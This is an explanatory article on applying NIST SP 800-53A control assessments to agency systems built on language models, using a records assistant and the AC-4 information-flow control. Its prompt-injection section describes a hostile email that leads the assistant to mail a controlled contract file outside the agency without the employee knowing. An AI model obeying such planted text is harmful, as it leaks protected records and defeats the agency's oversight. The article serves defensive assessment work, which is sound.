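# Assessing Language Models Under NIST SP 800-53A

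## How federal security controls are assessed and how language models produce output

A security control is a safeguard that an organization uses to protect a computer system and its information, such as a lock on a server room, a rule about who may open an account, or a filter on outgoing mail. U.S. federal agencies choose controls from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST describes it as a "comprehensive catalog of security and privacy safeguards". A companion volume, SP 800-53A, contains a procedure for assessing each control. Agencies carry out these procedures before a system goes into service, and a senior official uses the results to decide whether the system may run.

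A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. An agency system that includes one needs the same authorization as any other, and an assessor has to apply the same procedures to it.

### From choosing controls to an authority to operate

Agencies follow a sequence that NIST calls the Risk Management Framework. The agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. The rating of low, moderate or high determines the baseline, a starting set of controls from the catalog. The agency then adjusts the baseline to its circumstances and fills in the blanks that NIST left in many controls, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, the control on failed logins leaves the agency to decide how many wrong passwords in a row a user may enter, and over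 what period. The agency writes its choices into a system security plan and puts the controls in place.

The next step is assessment, which is meant to determine whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a web page last updated in September 2026. The agency selects an assessor or a team to write an assessment plan, get it approved, carry it out and report the findings. The agency then fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses, with dates for dealing with them, in a plan of action and milestones.

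The security plan, the assessment report and the list of weaknesses then go to the authorizing official, a senior person who answers for the risk. If the official accepts the risk, they grant the system an authority to operate, often with conditions or an expiry date. The agency then keeps checking the controls, which is called continuous monitoring. The assessor has no power to approve or block the system, and an official may authorize one with open weaknesses if the mission seems worth the risk. When NIST announced a draft of the current revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2021), it wrote that assessments are not about "checklists, simple pass/fail results", or paperwork for passing inspections. The findings inform the official's decision, and an official who takes a finding to mean more than the assessor's evidence supports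 will misjudge the risk.

Military and intelligence systems use the same catalog on a slightly different legal basis. NIST's standards do not bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve them. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, has adopted the catalog through its own instruction, which tells agencies how to select controls from SP 800-53. Biometric Update's *NIST drafts new safeguards for information systems, Internet of things* reported in 2017 that a joint task force of civil, defense and intelligence representatives had developed the draft of the catalog's Revision 5. NIST's glossary entry *examine* defines one of the assessment methods using both SP 800-53A and the committee's glossary, and the two definitions differ only in that NIST's includes privacy controls.

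### Methods, objects and findings

An assessor can use three methods, which Ross and Pillitteri define in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024). This NIST publication is for contractors' systems, and its procedures derive from SP 800-53A. To *examine* is to review, study, inspect or analyze something, and to *interview* is to hold discussions with individuals or groups. To *test* is to exercise something "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior", a phrase that NIST also uses in its definition for SP 800-53A.

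The "something" is an assessment object, and there are four kinds:

- Specifications are documents, such as policies, plans and designs.
- Mechanisms are safeguards in hardware, software or firmware.
- Activities are protective actions that involve people, such as running a backup or rehearsing the response to an incident.
- Individuals are the people who apply the other three.

Assessors examine specifications, mechanisms and activities, interview individuals, and test mechanisms and activities. A language model is software, so it is a mechanism. Asking a model what it would refuse to do is therefore a test, even if it resembles an interview, and the model's account of its own rules does not count as interview evidence as an administrator's would.

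Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage, which the agency sets in advance. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is. Coverage is how many objects the assessor looks at, of which types, and which ones in particular. Both have three levels, basic, focused, and comprehensive, and each level includes the one below it. An interagency group led by the Department of Justice wrote worked examples of the procedures, and NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains the levels in those examples with plain verbs. The table shows those verbs and how much inside knowledge a tester has at each level.

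| Level | Depth when examining documents | Depth when examining mechanisms | Depth when testing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review: a high-level look for required content and obvious errors | Observe: watch it run, or look at it directly | No knowledge of the internal structure | A representative sample of objects |
| Focused | Study: a more in-depth reading | Inspect: add active investigation | Some knowledge of the internal structure | The sample, plus objects that matter especially |
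| Comprehensive | Analyze: a thorough and detailed analysis | Analyze: the same, applied to operation or configuration | Substantial knowledge of the internal structure | A "sufficiently large" sample, plus those objects |

The testing column follows two more NIST glossary entries, *black box testing* for the basic level and *comprehensive testing* for the top level. In comprehensive testing of ordinary software, the assessor usually has the design documents and the source code. These would help less with a language model, because the code that runs the model is fairly short and the model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand.

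The levels also differ in what an assessor may conclude. *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and Dempsey, 2022), which NIST replaced with a new edition in May 2026, uses the same three levels and explains the difference. A basic examination is enough to determine whether safeguards are in place and "free of obvious errors". A focused one adds grounds for confidence that they work as intended. Only a comprehensive one adds grounds for confidence that they do so "on an ongoing and consistent basis". NIST does not specify the size of a "sufficiently large" sample; the agency decides after conferring with the assessors. The sample consists of objects such as servers, documents or staff, so coverage does not determine how many times an assessor should repeat the same test on the same object.

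Agencies have wide discretion over how they assess controls. Each procedure lists methods and objects to select from, and Ross and Pillitteri state that there is no expectation about how many an assessor must use. One option is penetration testing, in which assessors act as attackers.

The form of the result is much less flexible. Each procedure consists of one or more determination statements, which are single checkable claims about the control. NIST calls the outcome of carrying out one statement a finding, and it must be either *satisfied* or *other than satisfied*. *Satisfied* means that the control, on that point, produced a "fully acceptable result". *Other than satisfied* means that the assessor saw potential anomalies or could not get enough information to decide. An assessor who watches a mechanism work in 97 trials out of 100 still has to choose one of the two. The details can go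 into the assessment report, which, under NIST's glossary definition, also includes recommendations for correcting deficiencies.

### One procedure in full: information flow enforcement

A federal agency might use a language model as a records assistant. An employee types a request in ordinary English, and the model can search and read the agency's mail and files to answer it. The model can also send email. The agency's one firm rule is that the assistant must not send controlled records to anyone outside the agency. Controlled records are files containing controlled unclassified information, a category that a 2010 executive order established. According to Ross and colleagues, this category covers only information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard or to share only within limits.

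The control that fits this rule most closely is AC-4, information flow enforcement, from the catalog's access control family. AC-4 governs where information may travel, while AC-3 governs who may open it. The distinction matters for the assistant because an employee may be allowed to read a controlled record and to write to a supplier, even though the agency forbids sending the record to that supplier. *AC*, a copy of the access control family on an independent website, gives the control's text and the material for its assessment procedure, which runs as follows.

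| Part of the procedure | Content for AC-4 |
|---|---|
| Organization-defined parameter | The agency has defined its information flow control policies, both for the system itself and for its connections to other systems |
| Determination statement | "approved authorizations are enforced for controlling the flow of information", inside the system and across those connections, on the basis of the agency's policies |
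| Examine (select from) | Policies on access control and on information flow; procedures for enforcing flow rules; system design, security architecture and privacy architecture documents; configuration settings and the baseline configuration; the list of authorized flows; audit records; the security and privacy plans; other relevant records |
| Interview (select from) | System developers; system or network administrators; staff responsible for security and privacy, including those who develop the architecture |
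| Test (select from) | "Mechanisms implementing information flow enforcement policy" |

The parameter has its own determination, so the assessor checks that a policy exists before checking that anything enforces it. In the version for contractors' systems, which Ross and Pillitteri number 03.01.03, the main statement is split in two, one for flows within the system and one for flows between connected systems, so an assessor can record a different finding for each.

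For the records assistant, the agency might fill the blank with a policy that controlled records may be sent only between agency accounts. The assessor would examine that policy, the assistant's configuration and its logs of sent mail, and might interview the developers about what stops a forbidden message. To test the control, the assessor has to identify the mechanism that enforces the policy. NIST's discussion of AC-4 gives examples such as boundary devices that apply rule sets, packet filters that use header information, and message filters that use content. NIST also advises organizations to consider how trustworthy the filtering and inspection mechanisms are. The agency could place such a filter between the assistant and the outside world. Or it could write the rule into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, in which case the assessor would test the model as the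 enforcement mechanism.

AC-4 belongs to the moderate and high baselines. *AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement*, a third-party reference page on myctrl.tools, also lists it for the Defense Department's impact levels 4 to 6. These levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, up to Secret. At the level displayed on the page, the department sets no parameter values of its own.

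NIST (2022) published the current edition of SP 800-53A, Revision 5, in January 2022. The previous edition, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), lapsed a year later. NIST now amends Revision 5 through numbered releases. The latest is Release 5.2.0 of August 27, 2025, which NIST (2025) says focuses on the security and reliability of software updates and patches. NIST's change log, *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), last updated on July 24, 2026, lists no later release. The changes it lists for 5.2.0 include three new controls or enhancements, with their assessment procedures, but none to AC-4.

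### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The software that runs the model converts the input into a sequence of tokens and passes it through the network. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, with higher scores for likelier continuations. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. This random choice is called token sampling. (In an assessor's coverage, a "sample" is a selection of objects to look at.) Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-output token or reaches a length limit.

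A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *s_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of picking it is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so that the leading token nearly always wins. A high temperature flattens them.

Suppose someone asks the records assistant to forward a controlled file to an outside address, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. One begins a refusal (score 2), one begins a question back to the employee (score 1), and one begins a command to send the file (score 0). The scores are invented, but real systems use the same arithmetic to turn scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the assistant would start sending the file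 in roughly one run out of eleven, even with the same request and configuration each time. The chance that it starts sending the file falls below 2 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 19 percent at 2. Since each later token depends on those before it, two runs that first differ by a single token can produce quite different results.

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which in the example is the refusal. The scores still depend on the whole input. If the employee words the request differently, or a longer document precedes it, the network computes new scores, and the command to send may score highest. Temperature affects only the randomness of sampling, which is separate from the model's sensitivity to wording.

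A model's output is only text, so the model cannot send an email by itself. A developer who gives it a tool, such as a mail program, specifies a format for commands. The surrounding software scans the output for text in that format, carries out any command it finds, and adds the result to the model's input. Ordinary code therefore always runs after the model writes a command to send a file and before the file is sent.

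### Instructions, data and prompt injection

A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. For the records assistant, the sequence begins with the operator's standing instructions, including the rule about controlled records. The employee's request comes next, followed by any mail and files the software has fetched. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the text of a retrieved document. The model learns this tendency from examples, but nothing in how the network computes its scores prevents a sentence in a document from influencing the output just as an instruction would.

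Database software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program would run it. The remedy was to send commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats user input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because their usefulness depends on interpreting free text wherever it appears. For example, when an employee asks the assistant to do what the director's latest email requests, the assistant has to find instructions in that email.

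Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that a model reads, so that the model follows instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. An outsider could attack the records assistant by sending the agency an ordinary-looking inquiry that includes, near the end, an instruction for any AI system processing the message to find the latest contract file and email it to a certain address. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarize new mail, the software fetches the inquiry and places it in the model's input. The model writes a sentence or two of summary, then produces a command to send the file, which the software carries out. The employee did not ask for the file to be sent and may never find out that it was. The attacker needs neither a password nor a flaw in the agency's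 code.

Suppose the agency relies on the model to keep the rule, and an assessor tests AC-4. The expected behavior is easy to state, since no controlled record should leave. The "specified conditions" are harder to state, because they would have to include the model version, the temperature, the operator's instructions, the exact wording of the request and the contents of every message and file the software fetches, some of which outsiders write. The assessor might ask the assistant to mail a controlled record to a private address, see it refuse, and record the determination statement as satisfied. With the invented scores above and a temperature of 1, a single run of that test would have about a nine in ten chance of showing no attempt to send the file. The test also would not have included a hostile email.

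## The view that the procedures depend on reproducible software

An assessor who sees the records assistant refuse once, and marks AC-4 as satisfied on that basis, has followed the procedure correctly. The same finding would be sound for most ordinary software. On one view, the problem therefore lies in SP 800-53A itself, because its methods give reliable findings only about reproducible software. Such software gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions, and it follows paths that a programmer wrote and an assessor can read. A language model that samples its tokens is not reproducible, and no programmer wrote the rules by which it refuses or complies.

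NIST does not say that the procedures require reproducible software. It defines the three assessment methods without mentioning randomness or repeated runs. The 2014 edition's appendix on penetration testing uses the word "reproducible", but only to describe the log that testers keep. The argument for the view is based instead on what must be true of a system before an assessor's observations under these procedures can justify a finding.

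The clearest sign of this dependence is the definition of a test in NIST's glossary, which adds that the results "support the determination of security control effectiveness over time". An assessor may run a test once, and an official may rely on the result for months. With ordinary software, the result remains useful because the system will keep doing what it did in the test as long as nobody changes it. NIST's advice on reassessment fits the same assumption. According to *800-53a*, a set of notes on the current revision, new assessments may be necessary after a change to the system, its controls or its environment, and they concentrate on the controls that the change may have affected. Yet the records assistant can refuse in one run and send the file in the next without any change to the system.

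### How one check settles an account lockout

Dempsey, Eavy and Moore (2017), in *Automation Support for Security Control Assessments*, set out NIST's method for automating part of the assessor's work. They considered it "impractical and unrealistic" for most organizations to assess every control by hand as often as necessary. For each determination statement, the agency writes down the desired state, which is its policy in a form that a computer can compare with the actual state. A program then collects the actual state and looks for mismatches, called defects. Dempsey and colleagues present this comparison of a desired and an actual "state (or behavior)" as an application of the test method in SP 800-53A.

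Account lockout suits the method well. Suppose the agency has set the control's limit on failed logins to three, so the desired state is 3. The program reads the setting on a server, without anyone having to type a wrong password, and finds 5. The determination statement is then other than satisfied.

One reading of the setting is enough because login software runs the same code for every user and every wrong password. It counts consecutive failures for each account and locks the account when the count reaches the stored number. The assessor can therefore predict from a stored 5 what will happen next month to an account that does not exist yet. An assessor who prefers to test behavior can enter wrong passwords and watch the account stay open after the third and fourth and lock after the fifth. A second trial would give the same result unless somebody had changed the setting or the software.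 A stored 5 proves a violation, and a stored 3 is good evidence of compliance if the software is known to act on the setting.

The comparison can use a range or a threshold instead of one exact value. Takamura and Licata (2025), in *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring*, a draft revision of the 2017 volume, use the word *conformance* for a condition that falls within "one or more predefined parameters". They use *non-conformance* when the condition is missing or does not meet "acceptable levels", and they compare this to a finding of other than satisfied. An agency could therefore accept any lockout limit from one to three, or require the correct limit on at least 98 percent of laptops. Takamura and Licata write that they changed the terminology but kept the original method, so this latitude is not new.

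This counts against a crude version of the view, in which NIST's methods recognize only exact matches. An agency could write a tolerance for the records assistant too, such as no more than one forbidden email in 10,000 attempts. The assessor would then need to compare that tolerance with the assistant's failure rate, the share of runs over a stated set of inputs in which it breaks the rule. A lockout limit is a stored number, and the 98 percent is a tally of stored numbers, but the failure rate isn't stored anywhere. The assessor would have to estimate it from trials and defend the choice of trials.

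### The same check on the records assistant

For the assistant, the desired state is that controlled records go only to agency accounts. If the agency relies on the model to keep this rule, the closest thing to a stored setting is the sentence in the operator's instructions that states it. A program can check that the instructions match the approved text, but a match gives much less assurance than a correct lockout limit. Login software compares its count with the stored limit every time. The model computes its scores from many tokens, and the sentence supplies only a few of them, so it makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

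The assessor therefore has to test behavior, and a single run provides much less evidence than it does for the lockout. Two competent assessors testing the lockout would always agree, and repeating the test would add nothing. With the invented scores used earlier and a temperature of 1, the assistant begins to send the file in about 9 percent of runs. If two assessors each ran the identical test once, they would reach opposite findings about one time in six. An assessor who ran it ten times would still have about a 39 percent chance of seeing no attempt to send the file.

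A failing run also proves more than a passing one. If the assistant sends the file even once, the assessor has shown that it can break the rule, however often it later refuses, whereas a refusal shows only that it can refuse. The view therefore mainly challenges findings of "satisfied", which an authorizing official relies on when accepting a system's risk.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove the random choice of tokens and, at least in principle, make ten runs on the same input produce the same output. How well this works in practice has to be measured. Even if it worked perfectly, the assessor would know only how the assistant responds to one wording of one request, with one set of mail and files in its input. To record a finding about the control, the assessor has to infer from that result how the assistant would respond to all other inputs.

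### When one input can stand for many

Testers of ordinary software face this problem too, since nobody can try every input. A 2021 executive order directed NIST to recommend minimum standards for software testing, and NIST (2021) recommended eleven techniques. These include "black box" test cases, which testers choose without looking inside the program, and structural test cases, which they choose by studying its code. For either kind, testers commonly rely on equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that the program handles the same way, so one member can stand for the rest.

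A small example in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog itself, shows how this works. An agency has a form with a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100. NIST gives 387, abc and %K% as invalid entries. A simple program for this field would divide everything that anyone could type into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the program does |
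|---|---|---|
| Not a number | abc, %K% | Rejects the entry |
| A number below 1 | -5 | Rejects the entry |
| A number from 1 to 100 | 50 | Accepts the entry |
| A number above 100 | 387 | Rejects the entry |

One test from each class covers the field. A careful tester adds 0, 1, 100 and 101, because programmers easily write "less than" where they meant "at most". These eight entries then stand for an unlimited number. The entry 387 can stand for 388 because the program finds that each is larger than 100 and runs the same rejection code. A tester with the source code can confirm that there is no other path.

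The reasoning can fail even for ordinary software. A tester without the source code has to guess the classes from the specification, and may miss a special case that a developer added and forgot. Some programs also behave differently depending on timing or on what they did earlier. Fuzzing, another of the eleven techniques, feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input, partly to find such unexpected behavior. But when ordinary software behaves unexpectedly, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, correct them and test that path again.

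Code paths are almost useless for sorting a language model's inputs into classes, because nearly every request follows much the same path. The network performs similar multiplications and additions whatever the words are, and its behavior varies with the numbers being multiplied and added. A tester could run most of the code with a single request and still not know how the model would respond to the next one.

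The assessor can instead group requests by meaning. "Send this contract to my personal address" belongs with "I'm locked out of my account, so please forward the contract to my home email before the 3 p.m. deadline." AC-4 forbids both, and grouping them is a sensible way to plan a test. But the assessor chose these classes, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat two members of a class alike. It computes different scores for each. No one knows how to divide a model's inputs into classes whose members it is guaranteed to treat alike. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible requests of 20 tokens, most of them gibberish. The number wouldn't matter if a few such classes covered all the requests, as they do for the form field.

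### Counting objects and counting test cases

The coverage attribute of SP 800-53A, which mainly counts objects, rests on a similar assumption. Counting makes sense for an agency with 400 servers, where the main doubt is whether one is configured differently and each server the assessor checks reduces that doubt. But the records assistant may be a single object. An assessor who has tested it once has covered every object of that type, so the count gives no reason to test it again.

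NIST qualified this in a footnote to the 2014 edition, which has since lapsed. It said that when assessors test mechanisms, coverage also concerns how extensive the testing is. For software, NIST's examples are "the number of test cases and modules tested", and for hardware they include the range of inputs and of environmental conditions. This weakens the claim that coverage has nothing to do with inputs. An assessor could use the same reasoning to justify trying several hundred requests on the assistant. The footnote does not mention running one test case several times. NIST may have left this out because it expected a second run to give the same result as the first, but the footnote gives no reason.

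### What an assessor can learn by examining a model

For many controls, an assessor can avoid the problem of choosing inputs by studying how the mechanism works. For a comprehensive examination, NIST expects extensive evidence about a mechanism, including a description of its functions and, "where appropriate and available", its high-level design, low-level design and implementation information. An agency can obtain this material through its contracts. Under control enhancement SA-4(2), the agency requires the developer to provide design and implementation information, which can include source code.

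NIST explains in the catalog's discussion of SA-4(2) that a high-level design describes a system's subsystems and how they connect, while a low-level design describes the modules inside each subsystem. With a conventional mail filter, an assessor can trace the agency's rule from the policy to the design, then to a module, and then to the lines of code that compare the recipient's address with a list. Reading those lines gives the assessor grounds to say that the filter will work consistently, including on messages that nobody has tested.

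An assessor can examine much of the records assistant in the same way, including the code that fetches mail and carries out commands. But if the agency relies on the model to follow the rule, the assessor can trace the rule only as far as the model. The assessor could then examine the model's weights, the operator's instructions and the vendor's documentation.

The weights are the nearest equivalent to source code, because they determine the model's scores for any input. An assessor who has them can compare hashes to check that the agency is running the version it tested. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. NIST lists hashes among the details that design and implementation documentation can include. The assessor can also run the model privately and see the exact probability of each possible next token for a given input, which is more precise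 than counting outcomes over many runs. But no weight or group of weights is labeled as the rule about controlled records. Researchers can connect some patterns inside networks with particular concepts, but not reliably enough to rule out a behavior on inputs that nobody has run. An agency that rents a model usually does not receive the weights.

An assessor can examine the operator's instructions to establish that the rule is there, agrees with the agency's policy, is unambiguous and has not been altered since its approval. This is useful because a missing or garbled rule would be a defect. But the assessor also needs to find out how consistently the model follows the rule, which cannot be determined from its wording. An assessor used to firewalls may overlook this because the instructions look like a configuration file, and a firewall applies each of its rules to every packet it handles.

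A vendor's documentation may describe how the company trained the model, what uses it intended and how the model performed in the company's own tests. SP 800-53A allows assessors to use this kind of evidence. NIST counts product assessments, typically by independent laboratories, among an assessor's sources, and notes that they can go deeper than an agency's own assessments because so many systems use the same product. An encryption module that works correctly in a laboratory will work the same way in an agency that configures it identically. A model's behavior, however, depends on the instructions, tools and documents around it, and the vendor could not test it on the agency's mail. The vendor's results can help an agency choose between models, but they are weak evidence about whether this assistant will follow this rule.

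NIST's phrase "where appropriate and available" also allows an assessor to call an examination comprehensive without having seen anything that explains the model's behavior. The assessor would then have much less support for the confidence that NIST attaches to a comprehensive examination, which is that a control works "on an ongoing and consistent basis".

### What the agency's staff can explain

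Interviews depend on someone who understands the mechanism. At the comprehensive level, NIST expects assessors to hold "probing discussions" with the people they interview. The developer of a mail filter can answer probing questions, such as what happens when a message has one recipient inside the agency and one outside, or when an attachment has no marking. A developer who does not remember can find the answer in the code. The assessor can then test the same case to check the answer.

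The staff who run the records assistant can say which model they chose and why, who may edit its instructions, which tools it can use, what the logs record, and what they would do if it sent a controlled record to the wrong person. Their answers are proper evidence for controls on configuration, logging and incident response. But the staff cannot explain why the model refused a request yesterday or predict whether it would refuse a longer version tomorrow. They may have impressions from using it, but these amount to informal test results.

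Interviewing the vendor's engineers would only partly help. They can describe the examples they used to train the model to refuse and the kinds of request it still fails on, but they did not write a step that enforces the agency's rule, so they cannot point to one in the computation.

Ross and Pillitteri explain, for contractors' systems, that an assessor who cannot get enough information to decide should record a finding of "other than satisfied." If assessors applied this rule strictly to a rented model that serves as the enforcement mechanism, they would record the same adverse finding at agency after agency, however well each had built its system. The finding would be justified, but it would not help an official tell a careful design from a careless one.

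### Predictable behavior on invalid input

The catalog comes closest to stating the assumption in SI-10, information input validation, which contains the form field example. Under SI-10, an agency names certain inputs and checks that they are valid, using criteria such as character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. Under the enhancement SI-10(3), the agency also checks that the system responds to invalid inputs "in a predictable and documented manner". NIST explains that designers achieve this by specifying responses that bring the system into known states. The form that rejects 387, for example, displays an error message and waits for another entry.

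Some guidance for conventional products assumes this predictability. Tenable's *Big Sur*, a security company's copy of guidance for an older version of Apple's macOS, says of SI-10(3), "The technology inherently meets this requirement. No fix is required." STIG Viewer's *The Mainframe Product must behave in a predictable and documented manner* (2025), a copy of a requirement for mainframe software, warns that a system's response to invalid input may be disruptive or may make it "fail into an unsafe state". Its remedy is still to derive the correct behavior from the system's requirements and build it in.

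To apply SI-10(3) to the records assistant, the agency must first decide which inputs are invalid. It could use the usual criteria and reject messages that are too long or contain forbidden characters. Ordinary code around the model can enforce these limits, and an assessor can test them in an afternoon. But the hostile email that tells the assistant to forward a contract file is of normal length and in grammatical English, so it would count as valid. The assessor would record SI-10(3) as satisfied without having tested for the main danger.

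Alternatively, the agency could define any message that contains instructions from an outsider as invalid. SI-10(3) would then address the danger, but a person or a program would have to recognize such messages. Ordinary mail often contains instructions, and a supplier who writes "please send the signed form to our new address" may be honest. If the agency uses a language model to recognize these messages, the assessor has to ask how predictable that model is, which was the original difficulty.

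SI-10(6), on injection prevention, leaves less room for interpretation. NIST suggests two ways to keep injected data from acting as commands. One is an interface that separates data from code, as is done to prevent SQL injection. The other is output escaping, which uses special characters to mark whether the receiving program should trust the data. Both work because the receiving program follows a fixed grammar, but a language model does not follow one.

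SI-10(3) is nevertheless worded too narrowly to support the view. It requires predictable behavior only on invalid inputs, and NIST adds no matching requirement for valid ones. NIST may have thought that requirement too obvious to write down, which is a reasonable reading of how the catalog fits together. But a defender of the procedures can fairly reply that nothing in SI-10 makes a system fail its assessment for answering the same valid question in two different ways.

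### Randomness that the catalog already accepts

Other parts of the catalog show that NIST does not object to randomness or error as such. SI-8(3) has agencies use spam filters that learn, and such filters make mistakes. NIST gives the example of Bayesian filters, which estimate from past messages how likely a new one is to be spam. SI-13 has agencies determine the mean time to failure of chosen components and keep substitutes ready, on the expectation that the components will fail. SI-19(6) uses randomness as the safeguard by having agencies add "non-deterministic noise" to statistical results so that nobody can use them to learn about one person.

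SP 800-53A therefore works for some systems that are not deterministic. But the reasons these controls can be assessed do not apply to the records assistant. For SI-8(3), the assessor has to establish that the agency uses a filter that can learn, not that it stops every unwanted message. For SI-13, engineers can estimate a disk's lifetime from many similar disks, and people usually notice when a disk stops working. For SI-19(6), the noise in any single result is unpredictable, but a programmer chose its distribution. An assessor can read the code that adds the noise and check it against a mathematical definition of privacy that covers every record in the data.

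The determination statement for AC-4 is that "approved authorizations are enforced", and the agency's policy for controlled records allows no exceptions. If the agency relies on the model to enforce that policy, the assessor has to judge whether an absolute rule is enforced by observing a model whose errors follow no distribution that anyone chose, and that may send a file without anyone noticing. The view is most convincing when an absolute rule depends on the model in this way. It is much less convincing for a control that requires only that a safeguard be present, or for one that the agency enforces with ordinary code outside the model.

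## The view that existing procedures can already handle language models

The opposite view is that SP 800-53A already gives assessors what they need, and that an assessor who marks AC-4 as satisfied after seeing the model refuse once has planned a poor assessment. NIST does not limit a test to one run or require a system to give the same output twice. Each agency decides how to test its own systems, so it can test a language model differently from a login screen.

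NIST's statements about AI lean toward this view. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a NIST web page about an AI security project, states that the agency's controls can manage the risk to AI systems "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". On another page about the project, NIST described the Risk Management Framework as "technology neutral", so that agencies can apply it to any information system without modification. But the framework covers the whole sequence from choosing controls to authorizing a system, so that description could be true even if some of the assessment procedures within it needed rewriting.

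### How far an agency may tailor a procedure

The current edition's executive summary, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, repeats the warning in NIST's draft announcement against simple pass/fail results. It describes the procedures as an "initial starting point" and lets organizations tailor them, at their discretion, to the system and its surroundings. How thorough the assessment should be depends on how much assurance the risk requires.

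An agency can also write its own procedures. On a 2008 web page, NIST told agencies that they might need more specific procedures because of how they had implemented a control, and that they "must create" procedures for any control outside the catalog. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the current revision, includes the same step in planning an assessment.

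The agency with the records assistant could use this freedom in its assessment plan. The assessor would write 200 requests to send a controlled record outside the agency, some blunt and some with a plausible excuse. For half of them, the assessor would also plant hostile instructions in the mail that the assistant reads. The assessor would run each request 20 times, for a total of 4,000 runs, and report every run in which the assistant tried to send the record. This procedure fits NIST's definition of a test. The agency could also add its own control limiting how often the assistant may attempt a forbidden email, and write a procedure for assessing it.

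The one-run test is poor work by NIST's own standard. According to *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, the quality of the results depends on "the soundness of the rationale" for choosing the methods and objects. An assessor who knows that the assistant samples its tokens has no sound rationale for stopping after one run.

This is a good answer to the claim that the procedures prevent adequate testing. It is less helpful to the authorizing official who has to rely on the result, because the procedures allow 4,000 trials but don't require more than one. Two agencies could deploy the same assistant, test it with very different thoroughness, and both record AC-4 as satisfied.

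Yet NIST also wants agencies to compare findings. The 2008 page lists "more consistent, comparable, and repeatable" assessments as a benefit of standard procedures. In the 2014 edition, NIST wrote that a common foundation would help agencies accept one another's authorization decisions. An official who wanted to rely on another agency's authorization of a records assistant would have to read the assessment report to find out how many runs a "satisfied" finding was based on.

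### Assessing people, whose behavior also varies

SP 800-53A also covers people. Assessors test what people do, for example by exercising an agency's contingency plan, even though nobody expects a person to act identically every day.

Control SC-37 depends heavily on staff. It requires an agency to send certain items by a separate channel, such as a courier who delivers an encryption key so that the key never travels over the network it protects. In the 2014 edition, NIST lists the organization's processes for using such channels among the things to test, and the people who use them among those to interview. An employee in a hurry may eventually email a key, but an assessor can still find the control satisfied if the channel exists, the staff know the rule, and they followed it in the cases the assessor checked.

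An agency might ask the assessor to treat its language model like a human clerk. If a clerk did the records assistant's work, the agency would train the clerk, write the rule down, limit which files the clerk could open, and review the sent mail. The assessor would check these arrangements without asking for proof that the clerk would never make a mistake.

A clerk, however, would not satisfy AC-4. That procedure calls for testing the mechanisms that implement the flow policy, and a clerk is not a mechanism. An agency that relied only on a well-trained clerk to control the release of its records would have good evidence for its training controls and very little for AC-4. If an agency wants assessors to judge its model by the standards they apply to staff, it shouldn't also present the model as the mechanism that enforces the flow policy.

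People's mistakes also vary more than a model's. An email that tricks one clerk may not trick the next, and a clerk who has sent the wrong file will usually be more careful afterward. But all employees who use the records assistant use the same model, so an outsider who finds wording that works in one employee's session can expect it to work in many others.

### Malware scanners, spam filters and intrusion detection

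A better precedent is software that agencies already know is fallible. Malware scanners, spam filters, and intrusion detection systems all miss some of what they are meant to catch, yet assessors can still find the corresponding controls satisfied.

All three controls belong to the catalog's System and Information Integrity (SI) family. The determination statements follow each control's text, so that text shows what an assessor has to establish. The table summarizes the main requirements, using CSF Tools' *SI-3*, a copy of SI-8 from The Aerospace Corporation, and myctrl.tools' *SI-04 System Monitoring*.

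| Control | What the agency must do | Blanks the agency fills in |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Run scanners where data enters and leaves the system; update them automatically; configure scans, responses and alerts; deal with false positives | Type of scanner; how often and where to scan; whether to block, quarantine or do something else; who receives alerts |
| SI-8, spam protection | Run filters at the same points to detect and act on unsolicited messages; update them | None |
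| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch for attacks, signs of attacks and unauthorized connections; identify unauthorized use; place monitoring devices | Monitoring objectives; techniques for identifying unauthorized use |

None of the three controls sets a minimum detection rate or has a blank for one. An agency could write a rate into its monitoring objectives under SI-4, but it doesn't have to. The agency also chooses its tools. NIST's discussion of SI-4, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4 Mappings*, lists intrusion detection systems, scanners, and software that monitors audit records among the options.

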